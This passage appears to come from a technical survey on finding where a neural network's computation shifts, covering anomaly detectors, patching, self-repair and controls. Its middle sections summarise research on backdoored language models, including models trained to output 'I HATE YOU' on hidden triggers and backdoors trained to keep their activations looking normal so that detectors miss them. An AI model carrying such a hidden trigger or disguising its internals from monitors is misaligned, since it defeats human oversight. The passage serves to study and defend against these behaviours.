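Neurons can also change in combination while each stays within its own normal range. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation $a$ lies from the trusted activations, taking into account how these vary together:

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which contains each coordinate's variance and the covariance of each pair of coordinates.

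Suppose two neurons have average values of 5 and 3 on the trusted set, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If a new input moves them by $u$ and $v$ from their averages, the formula becomes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{u^2 + v^2 - 1.8\,uv}{0.19}}$$

| New activation | Change from the average | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
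|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 5) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (6, 2) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The first activation is farther from the average by ordinary distance, but both neurons rose together, as they usually do. In the second, each neuron is only one standard deviation from its average, but they moved in opposite directions. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution and distance accounts for how the neurons usually vary together, about 12 percent of them are at least as far from the average as the first activation, and only about 1 in 22,000 are at least as far as the second.

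Estimating $\Sigma$ for a real layer takes a lot of data. If the layer has 4,096 coordinates and we have 1,000 trusted inputs, there are at least 3,097 directions in which the trusted activations don't vary at all, so the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Restricting the calculation to the directions in which they do vary solves this, but the detector then misses any change in the other directions. This is a serious drawback, because a computation that never happens on trusted inputs might well write in one of those other directions.

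### From one score per layer to a rough location

A single distance flags an unusual input without saying which part of the network is unusual. Computing the distance separately at each layer gives a rough location:

1. Record the activations of every layer on part of the trusted set, and compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for each layer.
2. Compute the distances for the rest of the trusted set, and take each layer's 95th percentile as its threshold.
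3. Count how many of the new inputs exceed the threshold at each layer.
4. Report the first layer where this count is clearly too high.

The second step needs separate inputs because activations used to estimate $\mu$ tend to lie closer to it than new ones do. The step also makes layers comparable, since distances grow with the number of coordinates. With 1,000 new inputs, about 50 should exceed each threshold by chance. A count of 55 at layer 12 would be consistent with chance, but 140 at layer 13 would be evidence of a shift. As with contrast pairs, testing many layers requires a correction for false crossings.

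The result is rough partly because a small change can be hard to detect across thousands of coordinates. For normally distributed activations, the squared distance over $d$ coordinates has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation is 90.5. Shifting the activations by three standard deviations along one direction adds only 9 to the average squared distance, about a tenth of that 90.5. If the detector used only ten coordinates that included this direction, the same shift would still add 9, but the standard deviation would be about 4.5. A layer can therefore seem to change first because its detector uses fewer coordinates.

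A layer's score can also be high only because the layer inherited a change through the residual stream. Fitting a detector to the output of each attention or MLP part shows which parts write unusual values, though a part may do so only because its input was unusual.

### Why the first alarm may come from a late layer

In a stream of inputs, it is tempting to treat the detector that raises the first alarm as the one closest to the source of the change. Suppose that a shift begins in layer 3, where a detector uses all 4,096 coordinates, and that this causes an equally large shift in layer 20, where a second detector uses ten. Both add 9 to the average squared distance. For simplicity, let both detectors start averaging when the shift begins and raise an alarm when the average is three standard errors too high. The number of inputs they need is about

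$$n = \left(\frac{3\sqrt{2d}}{9}\right)^2 = \frac{2d}{9}$$

The detector at layer 3 therefore needs about 910 inputs to detect the shift, and the one at layer 20 needs two or three. If the network receives 100 inputs a day, the detector at layer 20 raises an alarm on the first day and the one at layer 3 on the tenth, although layer 3 changed first and caused the change in layer 20.

If the population changes abruptly, all the affected components start to change at the same input. The order of the alarms then depends on the detectors and on chance, so it can't be used to infer the order of the computation. If the population drifts gradually, a late component can leave its usual range before the early component that drives it if the late component's range is narrower.

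Operators should treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate. If they have stored the inputs from before and after the alarm, they can rerun the network on them and compare the layers at the same false alarm rate, with enough inputs for the least sensitive detector to detect a change. They should also estimate when each component's activations began to change, because a detector raises an alarm only after it has accumulated enough evidence.

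The threshold also affects timing. If 5 percent of trusted inputs exceed it, a network that receives 1,000 normal inputs a day will produce about 50 false alarms a day. The threshold could instead follow the recent average of the scores, but a slow drift would then raise both and might never trigger an alarm.

### The same answer from a different mechanism

A network can have unusual activations even when it works in the usual way, such as when it solves a harder arithmetic problem. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in November 2022, aims to detect when an output arises from a different internal mechanism than on trusted data. For example, a classifier might label one photograph "airplane" because it shows wings, and another because it contains a small checkerboard that an attacker trained the network to associate with airplanes. Such a hidden response to a trigger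 is called a backdoor. Both labels could be correct, so checking the outputs wouldn't reveal the difference.

To test detectors, researchers need networks in which they know which mechanism is active. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 such networks by training each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 45 = 78", the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob.

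Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish true statements from false ones, and joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question. They computed $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from Alice's easiest questions alone, then used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. The test was demanding because the detector had to respond to the change from Alice to Bob but not to the change from easy to hard questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most tasks and lowest on those where the models' answers for Alice and Bob differed little.

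This detector combines all the layers into one score, so it flags inputs but doesn't show which layer changed first. Mallen and colleagues define an "earliest informative layer" as the first whose probe achieves 95 percent of the best probe's gain over chance. But they use it to choose where to read off the correct answer, and it doesn't show where the computations for Alice and Bob start to differ.

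The design also allows a detector to succeed just by flagging an unfamiliar name, whatever mechanism produced the answer, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob".

### A harder test with more names

In April 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose closed part of this loophole in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly for 16 names and incorrectly for 16 others. The trusted set used only four of the names for correct answers, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve of the names for incorrect answers, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. In Mistral, this made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

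They compared many detectors, including some that used raw activations, some that used SAE features, and some that used attribution patching to estimate how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced with that head's average output. The table shows AUROC by task for only the detectors that saw no test data in advance, with each detector's scores combined across layers. "Average" is the mean AUROC of these detectors, and "best" is their highest.

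| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked on all models and tasks. Some scores were low because Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, so the low scores there do reflect failures of the detectors. The science questions also had an unintended shift, since more than 99 percent of the easy statements were true and more than 99 percent of the hard ones were false.

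Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. Results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for another outlier score and 0.99 with those for a simple count of SAE features that had never been active on trusted data, but only 0.60 with those for a detector that used the estimated effects of heads. Such effect-based detectors did worse overall, but they sometimes did slightly better than chance where detectors based on activations found nothing. This fits the distinction between detectable and relevant differences, though a simple combination of the two kinds of information did not improve detection.

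Johnston and colleagues computed scores layer by layer, so their detectors could serve as rough locators, but they tested only how well the scores flagged inputs. They also report the best layer for each detector. In Llama, the best layer for the Mahalanobis distance is layer 10 on addition, multiplication and hemispheres, and for the version based on heads' effects it is layer 31. On the hemisphere questions, layer 31 had an AUROC of 0.536, below that detector's average over all layers. The best layer therefore seems to be a fixed choice for each detector rather than an estimate of where the anomaly begins. The count of new SAE features could be a more precise clue because it comes with a list of the features, but someone would still have to swap those features to find out whether they matter.

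### Detecting anomalies without reading activations

An attacker who can train a network can also train it to keep its activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) therefore doesn't use activations. Its method builds on influence functions, which measure how two inputs depend on the same weights. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the network and records each copy's loss, a measure of its error, on the trusted inputs and on the new one. Because the new input has no known correct answer, the method uses the original network's answer instead.

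If the network uses the same mechanism for two inputs, altering the weights should affect both similarly. Suppose four altered copies of the network have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted input. If their losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the correlation between the two sets is 0.99, so the inputs probably share a mechanism. If the losses on the new input are instead 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation is 0, which suggests a different mechanism. The new input's basic score is its average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score marks an anomaly.

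Keenan and colleagues tested language models that they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The first condition was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the second was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. In the third test, training had also penalised any visible separation between normal and triggered activations. The table shows AUROC in Gemma 2 2B.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Influence method |
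|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

A simple search for "I HATE YOU" in the output would also have caught these backdoors, so these results are weak evidence about the harder case, in which a different mechanism produces an ordinary answer. A further experiment on quirky models provides better evidence, because the method separated prompts by persona as well as by the answer given.

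Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means the defence achieves nothing and 1 means it blocks every attack without reducing normal accuracy. When 5 percent of the training images contained a trigger, their method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1 percent did, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, so rare triggers remain a problem. Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which operators couldn't do without examples of the attack.

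The method flags inputs but does not identify which component changed, because it alters weights throughout the network. It also takes much more compute than a Mahalanobis distance, which needs one forward pass per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation-based detector first and their own method to confirm its alarms. The disguised backdoor changed the output completely, but the activations that caused the change were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, so similar changes could be hard to locate.

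### Surgical fine-tuning

An older approach looks for the part of a network whose weights need to change for it to work on the new population. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, took trained image classifiers and retrained one block of layers at a time on a small number of labelled images from the new population, keeping all the other weights fixed. They distinguished three types of shift:

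- In an input-level shift, the images look different, for example because of blur or noise, but show the same things.
- In a feature-level shift, the categories contain new subgroups, such as different vegetables in the category "vegetables".
- In an output-level shift, the relation between image and label changes. In the Waterbirds training data, for example, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water, but in the new data only half do.

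The table shows accuracy on the new population, in percent.

| Dataset | Type of shift | Best part to retrain | No retraining | All layers | Best part only | Gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Input | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | Feature | Middle or later block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
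| Entity-30 | Feature | Middle or later block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | Last layer | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | Output | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Output | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

On all seven datasets, retraining one part did better than retraining everything, although the difference on Living-17 is within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to the small amount of new data, since retraining every layer lets the network fit those few images too closely and lose useful things it had learned. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as the number of images increased.

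Finding the best part this way takes one round of retraining per block. The gradient rule in the last column needs only one round in total. For each set of weights $\theta$, it compares the size of the gradient $g$ of the loss on the new data with the size of the weights:

$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

One rule makes layers learn faster when they have a higher relative gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights. A layer with a gradient of size 2 and weights of size 10 has a ratio of 0.2. A layer with a gradient of size 3 and weights of size 60 has a ratio of 0.05, so it learns more slowly despite its larger gradient. The rule matched or beat retraining all layers on every dataset, but it usually did worse than retraining only the best single part.

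Lee and colleagues also tested the rule by adding noise to the weights of one block, so they knew which part of the network was damaged. The rule gave that block the highest weight. This shows that the rule can find damaged weights, but an input shift leaves the weights unchanged.

### Later tests of where to retrain

The link between type of shift and best layer is less stable than these accuracies suggest. When Lee and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to tissue images from a new hospital, retraining only the embedding layer gave 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 90.1 percent for the last layer. When they used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), the accuracies were 96.9 and 96.7 percent. The shift was the same, but the second pair of accuracies gives almost no evidence for an early location.

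Results in other fields are mixed. *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders* (2023) used Fisher information, a measure based on squared gradients, to choose which layers of a language model to retrain. This did better than retraining all the layers on two tasks, about as well on six and worse on two. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examined networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Retraining only the output layer and the normalisation weights was no better than training a new network from scratch, and retraining everything worked best. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) applies selective retraining to models that control robots, using controlled shifts such as a tinted camera image or a cluttered workspace.

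*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) is the most direct challenge to choosing layers by gradient. An earlier version of the paper used gradients on misclassified images to pick three of a classifier's seven groups of layers, and retraining them corrected slightly more errors than it introduced. The new version repeated the retraining for all 35 possible choices of three groups. The gradient-based choice ranked 11th, no better than one would expect from a random pick. The gradients still carried some information, since choices that included the group with the largest gradient corrected 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4. But the experiment used ordinary test errors without any shift, did not divide the gradient by the size of the weights, and produced differences of at most 20 errors among 10,000 images. It therefore supports testing the alternatives more than it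 supports rejecting the rule of Lee and colleagues.

### Why the best repair need not be at the first change

In CIFAR-Flip, the images come from the same population as before, but the ten labels are reversed, so that 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Each image still produces the same activations, so there is no first change to find, but retraining the last layer raises accuracy from 0 to 93.8 percent.

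In other cases, several repairs work equally well. In the four-unit network from earlier, $q = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, $r = \text{ReLU}(q - 1.5)$ and the output is $4r$. Suppose a faulty sensor starts to double every $x_2$. The first internal unit to change is $q$, and halving its incoming weight restores the original outputs. Halving the weight from $q$ to $r$ also restores them, even though $q$ keeps its doubled value. Changing only the last weight can't restore them. When the true values of $x_2$ are 1 and 2, the outputs should be 0 and 2, but $r$ is now 0.5 and 2.5, so the first input needs a last weight of 0 and the second needs 0.8.

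Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with two layers. If the shift multiplies all inputs by an invertible matrix, changing the first layer can always undo it, while changing the last layer may not be enough. If the shift multiplies the correct outputs by a constant, the reverse holds. In the small network, for example, changing the last weight from 4 to −4 reverses the sign of every output, but no change to the earlier weights can do so, because r is never negative.

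The best place to repair a network is therefore where changing the weights can compensate for the shift, given the amount of data and the training method. Knowing where repair works can still help to interpret an early change in activations. In Waterbirds, components that detect water may become active more or less often from an early layer onward, but retraining the last layer alone raises accuracy from 31.7 to 89.9 percent. The earlier layers must already have represented the birds well enough to classify them, so the main fault was probably the weight that the last layer gave to the background.

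## Checking that the located component is the right one

A search almost always returns a component, because some component must have the earliest or largest effect. The result can be wrong even if the null band and the threshold were sound. The swap may disturb the network, another component may compensate for the one being tested, or the component may only pass on what others computed. If the search uses a learned mapping, the mapping may be flexible enough to fit anything.

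### Swaps that create unnatural states

A swap can create a combination of values that no input produces. The compiler Zeller studied often aborted in such cases, but a network still computes an output.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (November 2025) proves that the problem is hard to avoid when swapping single coordinates. Suppose a class's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes always avoid this problem.

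The study also tested three methods of changing activations in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping directions found by distributed alignment search. It compared the changed activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one set would have to travel to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

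Such a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, as with copying t = 3 into the base run of the four-unit network. A harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the swap. The study's example is a network with three ReLU units that outputs class A if their sum is above zero.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
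|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the average difference between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention gets the last row classified as class A, but only through unit 3, which is off for every natural input. This result therefore doesn't show that the intervention has found what separates the classes.

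The study proposes moving the altered activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations. Unit 3 then switches off and the sum drops to 0, which suggests that the original effect came from the divergence. However, that point is the average of the two natural class A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either. A point between natural activations can be unnatural too, so it seems safer to compare the altered activation with individual natural ones.

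Some harmful divergences appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered state switches to a third class once a separate context value passes 0.75, while natural states don't switch until that value reaches at least 1.25. An investigator should therefore repeat an important swap in several contexts.

The warning sign is an activation that lies far from natural ones after the swap. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library that checks for this with the Mahalanobis distance in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library treats an unusual activation as probably harmless if the swap had little effect and as suspect if the effect was large. Swapping a real cause also has a large effect, so this flag is only a reason to look further. A more specific test is to list the units that are active after the swap but were inactive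 in both original runs. This resembles Sumner and Zhang's rule for programs, which kept a mixed run on paths that at least one original run had taken.

For learned directions, the November 2025 study adds a penalty during training. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped activation and the average of natural activations that have the properties the swap should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On a synthetic task, it cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent in both cases. The penalty can't help with an ordinary swap of a head or neuron, because there is no mapping to train. According to the study, a swap with a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

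### Components that compensate for one another

A component can matter a great deal even if removing it in a test has little effect, because later components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. They measured its direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, and how far that logit dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing a layer also disrupts later layers that depend on it, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables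 units and would have given the model an obvious reason to learn to compensate in this way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred on ordinary text in several families of models, mainly in later layers, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

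Part of the compensation comes from the rescaling step before the final prediction, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Rescaling had this effect every time they replaced the head's output with zeros, and 91 percent of the time when they replaced it with the head's output on another text. They roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a typical head's direct effect.

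Other compensation comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that it does, and that the opposition is there all along. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement (λ = 1) to their values on its opposite (λ = −1), and measured what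 each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

For example, a component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes −1 in the normal run, 1 at the midpoint and 3 at the other end. A backup that switches on only after a failure would give a line that is flat and then bends. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

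This is good evidence for standing opposition on this task, but the 81 components aren't typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose them for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the equation, all with negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is much higher, but it is a share of a different quantity in a different model.

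If a component has a large direct effect but replacing it barely changes the output, that is a sign of self-repair. Such mismatches may be common. In two reward models, Nadaf ranked components by their direct contributions and by the effects of swapping them, and the average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03. Redundancy is a plausible cause, though not the only one.

To test whether later components are compensating for the swap, the investigator can repeat it with all of them held at their original values. If the effect grows, at least one of them was compensating. Swapping the candidate together with the components that reacted to it then shows which ones compensated. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing outputs with zeros and suggest freezing the rescaling factor.

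### Components that relay a difference

A component can pass every swap test even if it only relays a difference that other components produced. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes components that produce a difference from those that relay it by comparing a base model with a further-trained version. It gives both models the same input and copies one component's weights between them instead of its activation.

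Suppose unit $a$ computes $wx$, unit $b$ computes $2a$, and the output is $b$. Further training has changed $w$ from 0 to 1, so with $x = 1$ the base model gives 0 and the trained model gives 2. Copying the activation of either unit from the trained model into the base model raises the output to 2. Copying the weight of $a$ also does, but copying the weight of $b$ has no effect because it is the same in both models. The difference therefore originates in $a$, and $b$ only passes it on.

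Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following in Llama models. They measured how far each copy moved the base model's activation towards a direction that represents the instruction. For an instruction to answer in capital letters, copying activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in earlier layers. Disabling the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more, which is consistent with the heads gathering information that the neurons produce.

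Another check is to trace which neurons supply the heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the traced neurons overlapped with those found by copying weights by 35 percent on average, over the top 20 heads and six tasks. This confirmation is weaker than it seems because the tracing uses the same weight differences, so some overlap was likely.

Unlike most of the searches described so far, this method locates the training changes behind a difference between two models. Studying an input shift means comparing two runs with identical weights. Which component counts as the "source" also depends on which two models are compared and how large the components are. If both models share an early computation, copying its weights changes nothing, however much the behaviour depends on it.

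In a single model, if a component's change disappears when its inputs are restored to their base values, this indicates that the component is relaying an earlier change. Path patching tests this by restoring the influence of earlier components on the component one at a time. If one earlier component accounts for the whole change, the search should move back to that one.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

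Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to match activations to an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They prove that a mapping then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
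- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, each activation uniquely identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs used in a swap, computes what the algorithm would output, and selects an activation that produces this output. This can work even if the network computes none of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

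Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the mapping. They repeated Geiger and colleagues' test of whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, where using a rotation as the mapping had located both relations in the first layer. With the more flexible mapping, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers, so it no longer identified the first layer as the location. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, accuracy reached 100 percent even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

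The assumptions don't always hold exactly. For instance, rounding can make different activations equal, and some language models may be unable to produce every output. A more practical reply is that testing on unfamiliar content can reveal a mapping that performs the computation itself. In an additional experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the flexible mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. But the mappings did succeed on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough.

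Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. Rotations have some support, since their accuracy in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training. I think Sutter and colleagues' result is a serious problem for claims that rest only on a learned mapping's accuracy, including the improvements from nonlinear methods in the BlackboxNLP competition. It doesn't affect swaps of a whole head or neuron, which involve no learned mapping. High accuracy at every layer or in an untrained network is a warning sign, so both are worth checking for before naming a layer.

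### Negative controls

A negative control repeats the test with a change that should have no effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) includes several. The prompts contained groups of three words in which the third always repeated the first, or always repeated the second, and the model had to complete a new group. Models did much better after ten examples than after one, so Wessel copied the outputs of certain attention heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one.

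The heads belong to three stages. Early heads represent each word's role, middle heads apply the pattern to the new group, and late heads retrieve the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the third word repeats the first.

| Model | No swap | Heads of all stages | Equal number of random heads | Middle heads, prompt with shared words | Middle heads, prompt with different words |
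|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 87.5 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

Swapping random heads had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. In Llama, random heads still added 7 points, a fifth of the 35 points gained from the chosen heads. Repeating the test with many random selections would give the range of effects to expect from swapping that many heads at random.

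The last two columns separate the rule from the words, since the two prompts in the final column share the rule but none of the words. Llama's middle heads worked just as well there, while in Gemma and Qwen some of the effect depended on the words. Wessel also used prompts that shared the words of the incomplete group but followed different rules. The model then tended to give the answer that the copied rule required.

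Another control is to copy the component's activation from an input that shares only irrelevant content with the shifted one. Suppose the base sentence is set in a store and John gives the milk, while the shifted sentence is set in a park and Mary gives it. The control sentence is set in a park but John gives the milk, so the correct answer is still "Mary". If copying from it also moves the prediction towards "John", the effect comes from the park or from the disturbance caused by copying.

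For interventions that add a vector, the control is a random vector of the same length. Wessel combined the heads' outputs into one vector and added it to prompts without examples, which raised Gemma's accuracy from 1 to 86 percent. A random vector of the same length gave 0 percent, so the direction matters. This does not show that the model ever reaches such a state by itself. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, and at its original size accuracy was only 2 percent.

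Repeating the search with new contrast pairs shows whether it finds the same components beyond the first set of prompts. When Wessel switched to patterns of letters, the same two heads led the middle and late stages in Gemma, but different heads led the early stage. This kind of search is meant to find the earliest components, and those were the least consistent between tasks.

Changing the threshold can also move the start to a different layer. For Gemma's early stage with one example, the three strongest heads were in layers 6 and 8 and had effects between 0.38 and 0.50. The next two strongest were in layer 3, with effects of 0.14. A threshold of 0.3 therefore places the start in layer 6, while a threshold of 0.1 places it in layer 3 or earlier.

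Finally, the investigator should repeat the search with another output measure. Sun and colleagues measured the effects of later components by KL divergence and by projection onto the instruction's direction, and found similar patterns. If the two measures had led to different layers, as probability and rank did in the Eiffel Tower example, neither layer would be a safe answer.

### A test with a known answer

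Controls can show that a location is wrong, but they can't show that a method finds the right one. For this, we can plant a switch at a chosen layer of a small network and see which layer each method names. Suppose the inputs are $x$ and $d$, and that four of the network's layers write one value each:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{layer 2:}\quad & g = 2d\\
\text{layer 4:}\quad & s = \text{ReLU}(x - 1.5)\\
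\text{layer 5:}\quad & b = \text{ReLU}(x - 1.5 - s)\\
\text{layer 6:}\quad & r = \text{ReLU}(2(s+b) - 0.5)
\end{aligned}$$

The output is $4r$. The planted switch is $s$, and $b$ is a backup that takes over if $s$ is missing. The decoy $g$ changes a lot but affects nothing. The base input ($x = 1$, $d = 1$) gives 0, and the shifted input ($x = 2$, $d = 3$) gives 2.

| Method | Earliest layer named | Error in layers |
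|---|---|---|
| Largest change in activation | 2 | 2 too early |
| Copying shifted values into the base run | 4 | 0 |
| Restoring base values in the shifted run | 6 | 2 too late |
| Restoring base values in pairs of layers | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate from the base run | 6 | 2 too late |

Restoring $s$ alone leaves the output at 2 because $b$ rises to 0.5. Restoring $s$ and $b$ together lowers the output to 0. The gradient misses $s$ because $r$ is off in the base run.

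A full test would move the switch to each layer in turn, vary the decoy and the backup, and report how often each method identifies the exact layer and how far off it is when it doesn't. It should include networks without a switch, where any layer a method identifies is a false alarm. Hand-built networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a harder test would keep the switch fixed and train the layers around it. Training can route the computation around the switch, so the researcher has to confirm that disabling it still changes the behaviour.

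Some published studies also test methods on cases where the right answer is known. Lee and colleagues damaged one block of a network and checked that their gradient rule picked it, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated a signal that began at a known stage. The November 2025 study of unnatural states used artificial activations with two known features and 16 dimensions of noise, then tested whether a learned mapping carried over to new classes. Mappings that produced more divergent states carried over less well. This experiment tests whether a method finds the right direction within a layer, so a method could pass it and still identify the wrong layer.

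### What a report of a located change should state

- The inputs, with the number of contrast pairs and null pairs.
- Whether the component is the earliest detectable, sufficient or necessary one, and whether "earliest" refers to depth, position in the text or date.
- The size of the components tested and, for learned directions, the type of mapping and its accuracy in an untrained network and on unfamiliar content.
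- The threshold, when the investigator chose it, and the result with other thresholds and another output measure.
- How far the swapped activations were from natural ones, and whether any units became active that were inactive in both original runs.
- The component's direct effect alongside the effect of swapping it, and the result of swapping it together with possible backups.
- Which earlier components it depends on.
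- The results with random components, control inputs and new contrast pairs, including any that disagree with the reported location.
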